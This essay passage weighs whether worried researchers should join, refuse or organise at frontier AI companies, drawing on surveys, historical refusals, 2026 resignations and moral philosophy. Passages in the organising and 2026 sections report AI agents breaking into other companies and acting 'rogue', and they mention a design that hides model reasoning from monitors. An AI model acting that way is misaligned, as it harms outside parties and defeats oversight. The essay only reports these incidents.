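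Automation could instead make a refusal matter more for a while. AI might write all the code and run all the experiments but still need people to choose what to investigate and to check the results. Progress would then depend on how fast those people worked, so losing one would matter more than losing an engineer does today. The remaining human jobs would probably be senior ones, so a junior researcher could lose leverage while her manager gained it.

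Astral Codex Ten advises employees to act soon because automated research could start making them obsolete as early as 2027. That date is speculative, but employees who save a threat of refusal for the most dangerous moment might be making it when companies need them least.

### What researchers say they would do

Companies will take a threatened refusal seriously only if enough people mean it. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed machine learning researchers about a comparable choice. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey.

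Each respondent considered two of three kinds of work, chosen at random: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and military logistics. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed other researchers doing this work in the country where they, the respondents, worked or studied. Those who opposed it then chose from a list of actions they would take if their own organisation decided to do it.

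Opposition depended heavily on the purpose of the work: 58% strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% surveillance and 6% logistics. Of those who opposed the weapons work, strongly or not, 75% said they would avoid doing it themselves and 42% (31% of everyone asked about weapons) said they would resign or threaten to. A quarter of everyone asked said they would speak out in public. For surveillance and logistics too, most opponents said they would avoid the project, complain to a superior and sign a petition. Only 4% of the opponents of surveillance work said they would do nothing.

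If 31% of the 2,000 researchers in the invented example refused, that would be 620 people, more than the 500 who delayed the field by a month. But the number would probably be lower. Survey respondents were more likely to be academics than nonrespondents were, and few academics would have had to act on their answer, since few university departments were about to build autonomous weapons. The answer "resign or threaten to resign" also includes people who would only threaten, which is much easier than resigning. And researchers who object to autonomous weapons may not object as strongly to a general-purpose model that might cause a catastrophe later.

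Google's staff had faced a real case the year before, when the company was helping to analyse drone footage for Project Maven, a US Defense Department computer vision programme. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen resigned. Google's parent company then had around 85,000 employees, so about 3.5% signed and roughly one in 7,000 resigned. These figures probably overstate the gap between what people say and what they do, because most employees were not machine learning researchers, and Google gave way before many of them had to decide whether to resign. Still, they suggest that people are far more willing to sign a petition than to resign.

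Later events fit that pattern. In early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter about military AI, warning that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. In April Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon anyway. In HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who had helped organise protests and later left, said petitions weren't enough: "We should have gone on strike this year."

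Newer surveys don't show what frontier staff would do either. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, but mainly asked when they expected various advances and how worried they were. To find out, someone would have to ask frontier staff about specific conditions, such as how many colleagues would have to join them, and then compare their answers with what happened.

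### What earlier refusals achieved

In early 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard tried to stop his colleagues from publishing research on nuclear fission. He suspected that a splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons to split others, which would make a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb possible, and he didn't want German scientists to find out. Several physicists in the United States agreed to hold back their results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not, and that was enough to defeat the agreement. The group published its measurements of the neutrons in two papers that spring. Within days of the second, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive.

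Secrecy worked better a year later. The war had given physicists a stronger reason to cooperate, and American journals sent papers on fission to a committee that could delay publication. One of the withheld measurements showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German team got a misleading result for graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this set back the German programme. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British work on fission had vanished from the journals, inferred that it had become secret and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

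Szilard was trying to keep the bomb from one enemy, and he helped persuade the American government to begin its own research. He therefore had more in common with people who want to keep AI research private among careful developers than with people who want everyone to stop.

Joseph Rotblat's refusal was more complete. He was a Polish-born physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project, the Allied effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would get one first. In late 1944 he learned that Germany had given up, and he left Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Security officials suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They finished the bomb in the summer of 1945.

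His departure had no visible effect on the project, as expected from the calculation above for one person among thousands. Because he kept quiet about leaving, his example couldn't persuade anyone else to leave either. His later influence came from public work. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss disarmament, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. Leaving may have given him more authority in that role, though many physicists who stayed to finish the bomb also became effective campaigners for arms control.

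In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois asked academics to pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. By May 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the combined faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments. The programme continued. Most of its money went to defence contractors and government laboratories, and officials said plenty of other academics were still applying.

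The programme could therefore largely do without the labour that the pledge withheld. But the pledge gave lawmakers evidence that many of the best-qualified people thought the shield wouldn't work, while Congress was giving the programme much less than Reagan asked for. Technical studies, arms control and the federal deficit also influenced Congress, so nobody can say how much of the reduction came from the pledge. Any effect it had probably came from the signatories' reputations rather than from the work they withheld.

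Project Maven is the clearest success of the four. Google decided not to renew the contract. Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers the next year, and 59% supported the decision while 9% opposed it. The protesters wanted one company to end one contract, which its managers could do on their own. The contract was small for Google, while its machine learning staff were valuable and could easily find other jobs. The protest also became public, so rejecting the protesters' demand might have hurt recruitment.

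But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The employees changed who did the work and perhaps slowed it for a time. Google's withdrawal did not prove permanent. After the protest, the company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025.

Staff would find it much harder to make a frontier company stop training more powerful models. Google could abandon Maven without harming its main business, whereas more powerful models are the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A demand for safeguards or for a delay to a particular model would be more like the Maven protest.

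OpenAI's employees once forced a much larger decision. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and people acceptable to him replaced most of the board. 80,000 Hours treats this as a reason to doubt whether OpenAI would reliably put safety first. The staff had one simple demand, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they could carry out the threat together at little cost. Many also owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving. The episode shows that staff can overrule a board if nearly all of them take part, but it is weaker evidence about a demand that would cost them money and that many of their colleagues oppose.

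### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the largest collective statement by AI staff so far. They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing everyone down together, but the statement did not involve a refusal to work.

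The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development if it became necessary. They hadn't asked for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, though news reports often presented them as calling for a slowdown. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would become necessary, only that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

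The moderate wording attracted people who would never have signed a demand to stop, including Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) listed 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 a few days later. Of the first-day signatories, 267 (nearly a quarter) withheld their names from the public, which is striking given that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Some may have worked for companies that hadn't endorsed it, or worried about future employers.

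By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that thezvi reproduces. Together the signatories made up about 4% of the staff at the three companies. If 4% of the researchers in the invented example left and nobody replaced them, the field would fall about a week behind in a year. The delay might be longer in reality, because senior researchers were overrepresented among the signatories, but it would still be far short of the slowdown many of them wanted to make possible.

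Nate Soares thought the statement was decent but too soft. The signatories began by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares compared them to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, yet start by praising its benefits for commuters. If experts were that divided, he wrote, the authorities would close the bridge at once. He also thought that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity, so readers might assume something much milder than some signatories meant.

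thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but considered this the price of getting so many important people to sign. Both are probably right. A clearer warning would have told the public more about what some signatories believe, but a smaller group of known critics would have been easier for politicians to ignore.

Several signatories explained why they had signed but stayed at work. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which no company or country would stop alone, so they had to coordinate to survive. On this view, someone who quits alone makes a sacrifice that has little effect, while a shared agreement could change what everyone builds. The illustrative calculation for a single refuser supports the claim about quitting alone, but it doesn't show that a statement with no threat behind it will bring about such an agreement.

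### Organising after the letter

By September some staff had moved from asking the government for tools to asking their employers for a pause. Six of the dozen employees interviewed for the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) said workers were urging top executives to pause until the technology had proper safeguards. Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei then published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly backed him.

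The employees' bosses had other reasons to change course. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed a week before the July statement that its AI agents had broken into at least two other companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. The employees probably made it easier for executives to call for caution, and the incident gave both groups a reason to do so. It is also much harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace than to agree to one publicly.

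The Irish Times reported that the companies also fear breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. Astral Codex Ten argues that employees could get around this problem, because deals between groups of workers attract less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies.

The essay's example is a new model design that would make an AI's reasoning harder to monitor. Suppose OpenAI's managers say they must build it because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their managers ordered the same thing. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other would overtake it. Employees could also notice cheating more easily than outsiders, who usually can't see what a company is training.

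Striking together avoids the main weakness of refusing alone, but the legal protection is incomplete. In the United States, two or more employees who act together over working conditions have some protection from dismissal, even without a recognised union. They could argue that automating AI research affects their working conditions because it threatens their jobs. A strike about the fate of humanity would not qualify as easily, and the essay concedes that its own example may be on the border of legality. Even when the law protects a strike, a company can sometimes hire permanent replacements. The essay argues that companies would not risk this with top researchers, who are too hard to replace, but that gives less reassurance to other employees.

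By late 2026 the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was supporting employees who wanted to organise and looking for ways to do more. Possible demands included that the companies disclose how much computing power they devote to safety and that they keep their September promises to admit independent evaluators. These demands are more like what the Maven protesters achieved than a halt to training is, because managers could accept them without giving up their main product.

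Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that if staff at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to work on a design, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it. Unless other developers or governments adopted the same limit, the agreement could delay the design only until another company was able to build it.

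## Whether insiders change the company or the company changes them

Employees can press a company to be careful only if they still want to after several years there. People who recommend jobs at frontier companies expect worried staff to influence the company's decisions, while critics expect the company to change what the staff believe. Both can be true of the same person. In her second year, a researcher might persuade her managers to adopt a better safety test, but by her fourth she might have stopped asking whether they should build the model at all.

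One contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection thinks safety researchers do much of their good by influencing their organisations and their field, rather than through their research. Elmore thinks one worried person who joins a company of a thousand people racing its rivals has no such influence. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she wrote, "The influence goes entirely the other way."

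### What would count as evidence

To show that staff changed a decision, we would need to know what the company had planned before they objected, and to rule out other causes. If a company delays a model after a staff protest and a serious accident, the accident alone may have caused the delay. Companies rarely publish their internal arguments, so outsiders usually know only the order of events.

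Changed judgement is easier to test, at least in principle. Someone could survey everyone who gets an offer from a frontier company's safety team, including those who decline, and repeat the survey every year. It would ask how dangerous they think AI is and whether they think the company does more good than harm. If only those who joined came to see the company more favourably, the cause might be social pressure or something they learned inside.

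Former employees can help show whether insiders change their minds because of what they learn or because of pressure. A former employee still knows what she learned at the company, but she no longer draws its salary or eats lunch with its staff. If her opinion swings back after she leaves, pressure is the more likely cause of the original change. This isn't conclusive, because her new friends and colleagues will influence her too.

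### What OpenAI promised its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Capability researchers want computing power more than anything else, so the promise suggested that staff worried about safety had real influence.

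But the team never received that share, Fortune reported the following year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

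Worried staff could therefore get a large promise from OpenAI but couldn't make the company keep it. The episode is weaker evidence that the company changes people's judgement, since both leaders gave up powerful jobs and Leike publicly explained why. One of the better-documented changes at OpenAI that year came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April. He refused to sign the company's severance terms and described them to a reporter, and OpenAI dropped them after the outcry.

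### Decisions that staff may have changed in 2026

In the most promising recent case, OpenAI announced in the week before 3 October 2026 that it was scrapping the release of a model after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. Giving up a release is expensive, and the researchers' warning came first. But it was their job to report what they found. They may have had to fight for the decision, or their managers may have agreed as soon as they saw the results. OpenAI had also just told more than 100 organisations about rogue activity by its agents, so it had other reasons for caution.

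The pauses in training that summer are harder to credit to staff. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic acted "partly in response" to mounting concern, including the employees' letter in July. But both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models, which would have justified a pause even without the letter. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that when the companies disclosed the break-ins, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

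Anthropic later made larger sacrifices. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, credits the company with delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He had left about three months earlier and is critical of the company, which makes his praise more believable. But he doesn't say staff pressure caused these decisions.

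None of these accounts identifies staff pressure as the main cause, but it may have mattered in all of them. An executive who gets the same warning from a failed test, a public scandal and her best engineers may not know which one persuaded her.

Dario Amodei claims that job candidates can change a company they never join. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he wrote, rivals become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). The claim makes Anthropic look good, and Amodei gives no example of a rival that changed. If he is right, researchers can influence a company by refusing its job offer and explaining why, which supports refusal as much as it supports joining Anthropic.

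Another 80,000 Hours contributor would judge an employee by how much she improves trust between companies. The contributor thinks a capabilities job at a large company is worth taking if she can, without deceiving anyone, lower by 1% the probability that one company assigns to another betraying it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too little, and 10% would be more than enough. Nobody can measure trust this precisely, but this sort of influence has become more valuable now that companies are discussing whether to slow down together. Zarkesh thinks that working at Anthropic makes it harder to trust the other companies.

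### How a company can change what people believe

Several 80,000 Hours contributors who were open to these jobs still saw the danger. One advised readers to always assume that their surroundings affect them. In this contributor's experience, people at companies that advance capabilities tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, probably in large part because of social conformity and motivated reasoning.

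Another contributor described how a company might change someone who works there, a process the contributor calls value drift. Someone joins OpenAI or Google DeepMind to learn about machine learning, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually she agrees that the risk is overblown, though she has heard no argument for this that would have convinced her when she started.

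A simple model shows why a newcomer is likely to change more than her colleagues. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, while each of her 999 colleagues puts it at 10%. Every month, everyone moves a twentieth of the way towards the company's average, which is 10.02%. After a year her estimate is about 21%. After three years it is about 13%, and each colleague's estimate has risen by less than 0.02 of a percentage point.

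One of Elmore's readers suggested that the total influence people exert on one another must equal the total they receive, although almost everyone thinks they exert more. The two balance in the model, but her influence is spread over 999 people, while all of theirs falls on her. If 200 of the 1,000 had started at 30%, everyone would have moved towards 14%, so it helps to have colleagues who agree. Seniority also helps, since people give a respected leader's opinion more weight than a recruit's.

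The warning about complacency looks less accurate in 2026 than when the contributors wrote it, because many employees of frontier companies are openly afraid of what they are building. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team, describes a different change, in how its staff see their competitors. In his account, Anthropic justifies building dangerous AI partly by arguing that others can't be trusted to lead the race. This gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, since their own work becomes harder to defend the more they trust OpenAI.

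Noticing the pressure to conform evidently didn't protect Zarkesh from it. He called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he worked there, but didn't realise that its distrust might be making enemies of important partners, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. He says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, had a similar impression. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he spoke of "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. Distrust can also be correct. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical reasons.

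#### Money

Pay gives employees a financial reason not to conclude that their company does harm. An employee who reaches that conclusion may feel obliged to quit, giving up a large salary and any shares that haven't vested. Once the shares vest, she can leave without losing them, but they are still worth more if the company prospers. Elmore raises this problem even for small outside investors, whose fortunes become tied to the company's.

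Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He did still own shares in OpenAI. Axios noted that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly worked for years and had presumably kept their stock.

Two of the best-known defenders of working inside AI companies have personal interests at stake. Holden Karnofsky has disclosed his stake in Anthropic, which helps listeners discount his opinion but doesn't help him discount it himself. Carlsmith left a charitable foundation for Anthropic, presumably for much more money, and Elmore called him a sellout. Their interests are a good reason to check their arguments carefully, and both men have argued in public at enough length for critics to do so.

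#### Who stays and who gets heard

A company's staff can become more approving of it even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a 100-person safety team has 40 members who doubt that the company does more good than harm and 60 who believe it does. If 30% of the doubters and 10% of the believers leave each year, and the company hires nobody, about 20 doubters and 49 believers remain after two years, so the share of doubters falls from 40% to 29%. Hiring can strengthen the effect, because people who approve of a company are more likely to apply.

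Growth makes it harder for a newcomer to be heard. Sukheja reports that Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to around 5,300 by its share offering. The contributor who warned of value drift also points out that if advanced AI arrives soon, safety-minded staff have less time to reach influential positions.

Lack of access can also affect a junior employee's judgement. If she can't attend the meeting where executives decide to release a model, she has to rely on their explanation of the decision. By the time she is senior enough to attend, she may have spent years trusting the people whose decisions she hoped to question.

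A more encouraging contributor thinks that even ordinary employees are part of an organisation's conscience, and that criticism carries far more weight from someone who does her job well. The contributor recommends spending at least 95% of working time on the job and the rest questioning the company's actions and speaking up. This is sensible advice for someone in a safety job, but in a capabilities job the 95% is the work that the refusers object to, so the criticism would have to achieve a lot to make up for it.

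### Changing one's mind for good reasons

Some employees probably also change their minds because of what they learn on the job. Over several years, they can study unreleased models, hear about failed experiments and watch how executives behave under pressure.

Leike's career could support either view. He left OpenAI in protest, joined Anthropic and argued in January 2026 that alignment increasingly looked solvable. He based this partly on how models had behaved as companies scaled up their training, and outsiders can examine that evidence too. A suspicious reader could still put his optimism down to his new employer, but he published his argument, and the contributor who described value drift was worried about people who change their minds without a good one.

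One of Elmore's critics said the idea of inevitable corruption didn't match their impression, and asked how the corruption showed itself. In that discussion, Elmore mostly described how the companies had behaved and how employees avoided speaking out. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither shows that individual employees' beliefs became less accurate.

People outside the companies conform too. A campaigner whose friends all oppose Anthropic would find it awkward to conclude that the company does more good than harm. Zarkesh's views hardened over three months in which he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists. Leaving may have freed him from Anthropic's biases, but some of the people he met had their own, and some worked for its rivals.

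### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left the company in February. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told his colleagues that he had achieved what he wanted there. He had helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into use, and he was especially proud of his recent work on internal transparency. But he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He said the organisation constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most".

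Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that these pressures fell on the safety team, but Sharma wrote about the organisation as a whole. He also blamed the world's peril on several connected crises, not just AI. Confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing the internal documents that set out his concerns in more detail, so outsiders can't tell whether his transparency work changed any decisions.

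Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI after it made a deal with the Pentagon. She disagreed with the decision, but Gizmodo quoted her as saying she had deep respect for Sam Altman and the team. In August, Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR.

Coxon's resignation in early September reached far more people. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In a post reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both his former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must build the technology because nobody else would do it responsibly. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions rather than stay quiet because "it's happening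 anyway".

He was more generous to Anthropic than the headlines suggested. He told Axios he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that racing would eventually force it to. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build superhuman AI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If so, working at an AI company may change what people say publicly more than what they believe.

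Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day about the danger and about Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence, though he thought the risk from current models was low. He stayed in his job. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* attributes their different choices to a disagreement over the argument that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. Coxon no longer thought this was a good enough reason to stay, while Hubinger did.

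Hubinger's reply is evidence against the strongest version of Elmore's claim. His job hasn't convinced him that alignment is easy or stopped him from saying that it isn't. But he could be right about the danger and still think too highly of his employer, the bias Zarkesh says he noticed in himself only after leaving.

The following week Bilal Chughtai, who had worked on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced that he had resigned too. Asianet Newsable reported that he thought AI could "kill us all" and that capabilities were improving much faster than alignment research. He asked companies to coordinate to end what he called a "manic race".

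In October David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit OpenAI after more than three years. He had helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He blamed the company's culture of learning by trial and error and thought AI companies should be run more like nuclear power plants. In Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

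#### Why both sides can use these cases

Supporters of working inside can point out that, as employees, Sharma put safeguards into use and Robinson helped write rules that OpenAI is still accountable for. Their opponents can reply that both men left dissatisfied. Coxon got attention by quitting, and his post had more than 115 million views within days and prompted Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks to speak up.

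The cases are just as ambiguous about whether working in the industry distorts judgement. Zarkesh says that his was distorted. Coxon and Chughtai spent years in the industry and left more alarmed, or at least no less willing to act on their alarm, which suggests that the industry doesn't corrupt everyone's judgement.

People who resign in public are also unrepresentative of insiders. Employees who win their arguments or come to share the company's views have less reason to leave, so they probably stay, and outsiders hear little from them. Public resignations therefore leave out many of the best examples of both influence and changed judgement.

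Many other people leave without a warning. VKTR reported that around the time Sharma left Anthropic, two researchers also left to start something new, and Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked there on safety, went to OpenAI. Journalists had much less reason to write about these departures. We therefore can't use the resignation letters to estimate how many of the thousands of people at these companies have influenced their employer or adopted its views. Zarkesh's remark that few people leave Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, since people may stay because they are doing good, are well paid or see everyone around them staying.

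### Can people protect their judgement?

The contributor who warned of value drift would support taking a capabilities job to gain skills only if the person took precautions, such as keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read new work about the risk. Friends outside the company can raise objections that colleagues no longer mention, and they make leaving less lonely. Zarkesh's experience suggests that such conversations can be powerful, although most of his took place after he quit.

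An employee's friends are a weaker check on her if they all think alike. Many people in AI safety know someone at Anthropic, and Elmore believes that they go easy on the company partly for that reason. An employee would do better to have at least one friend who thinks she should resign. Elmore has said that she won't be friends with people who work for AI companies, though she will help them leave. That may discourage some people from joining, but it deprives those who have already joined of a critic. Even a good friend can't assess confidential evidence that she isn't allowed to see.

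A reader who replied to Elmore suggested living well below an AI company's salary. If a researcher takes home $250,000 a year and spends $80,000, she saves enough each year to live for more than two years without income, so she can afford to resign when she thinks she should. Another contributor advised people to keep asking themselves whether they could still switch to a job devoted entirely to doing good.

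Saving makes a researcher less dependent on a salary but does little about the financial interest that comes with shares, which may be worth far more. Giving the money away would remove some of the personal interest, but it could also create a new reason to stay. Another of Elmore's readers argued that someone who quits might have $100,000 a year less to donate. Elmore replied that such people could earn similar salaries elsewhere, and she doubted that many of them donated at all.

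The first of these readers also proposed that employees publicly commit to "yellow lines", at which they would seriously reconsider their jobs, and "red lines", at which they would leave. Someone who writes these down before joining can later compare the company with what she used to find unacceptable, which helps her notice gradual change. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Each step may have looked small to someone who had accepted the one before.

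A researcher's red line is only useful if she can tell when the company has crossed it. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" lets her decide later what counts as reckless. "I will leave if it releases a model that has failed one of its published safety tests" is much harder to reinterpret, provided that she would learn of the failure. She can still rewrite a promise to herself, just as Anthropic revised its safety policy in February to remove its pledge to halt development. Giving a list of her red lines to a critical friend would make rewriting them more embarrassing. But a list can't cover dangers she didn't foresee, and a rigid one might make her leave when she could do the most good by staying.

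The contributor who warned about conformity would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some time at AI companies and some time at a non-profit, at a university or working independently. This requires a bigger sacrifice than the other precautions, because she gives up access and perhaps a promotion, and the company may not want her back. But she doesn't have to notice her own bias while still at the company, which Zarkesh couldn't fully do. Before she joins, she could agree on a date, perhaps two years ahead, when she will leave unless people outside the company find her reasons for staying convincing.

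## Whether it is wrong to join a harmful project in order to do good

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain his wife's job puts on the family is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on with or without him. If George refuses, the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably push the research faster. The older chemist is helping George partly because he is alarmed by the other man's zeal.

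The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being results from them, would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks George would be wrong to take it. Many safety-minded researchers have heard the older chemist's argument from friends at AI companies, so it matters whether Williams is right.

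### What Williams means by integrity

If only outcomes matter, a person is as responsible for what she fails to prevent as for what she does. Williams calls this negative responsibility. On this view, George would be to blame for the extra progress that the zealous chemist makes after George turns the job down.

Williams objects that this ignores the difference between George's projects and the other man's. People build their lives around commitments to a person, a career or a cause, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George gets from it as one item in the total. If the total favors working on the weapons, George must drop the commitment. But the total favors that only because another chemist wants to make them, so the other man's ambition becomes George's reason to make them too.

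Williams uses "integrity" to mean acting from one's own deepest convictions, which has little to do with honesty or a clean record. He writes that telling George to set his convictions aside whenever other people's plans change the utilitarian calculation is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

Williams thinks utilitarians miss the point if they reply that George's guilt should count too. If taking the job is best, a utilitarian has to regard the guilt as irrational and give it little or no weight. George's guilt expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so he doesn't experience it as a discomfort to weigh against his salary.

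But integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences. In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious. He gives no rule for telling the two cases apart, but he suggests asking how far Jim's objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed.

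AI researchers disagree on that question too. Most people who worry about AI object to building it because it might kill people, so they have a reason to take a job that would make that less likely. Someone who thinks that nobody should create a mind they can't control, whatever the odds, is more like George.

Both examples are also simpler than a real job offer. Jim knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, whereas a researcher has to guess. George has no other job prospects, but someone with an offer from a frontier company usually has several. Williams admits that such examples arbitrarily restrict the alternatives.

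### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) examines the excuse of a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says that someone else would do the job if he didn't. A hired killer could give the same excuse, but Glover thinks that people who judge acts mainly by their consequences, as he does, will find it hard to refute.

Glover begins with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each steals the lunch of a different villager, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from each of the hundred plates instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody, yet every plate is empty. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible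 for a hundredth of the noticeable harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle also applies to risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 researchers together raise the chance of an accident that would kill eight billion people by one percentage point. The expected toll is 80 million deaths, or 40,000 per researcher if divided equally. A researcher therefore cannot excuse her contribution to the project on the grounds that it is small.

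This still doesn't answer the scientist, because if another bandit would have taken the same beans, the villagers would have gone hungry anyway. Glover answers by looking at the side effects. If the scientist turns down the post, he might find useful research elsewhere, which the person who takes it instead might not have looked for. Taking the post makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while refusing on principle makes it a little less so and leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he plans to take the job and work slowly on purpose, he will have to deceive people constantly, and that habit is hard to confine to one part of life.

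Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves. For example, people sell a falling currency because others are selling it. A custom of refusing certain jobs could grow or collapse in the same way.

Williams doubted that George's example would influence anyone, since George wasn't prominent and other chemists had probably made up their minds. The AI field is different because researchers pay close attention to where their colleagues work. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, two of its team leaders publicly expressed the same alarm.

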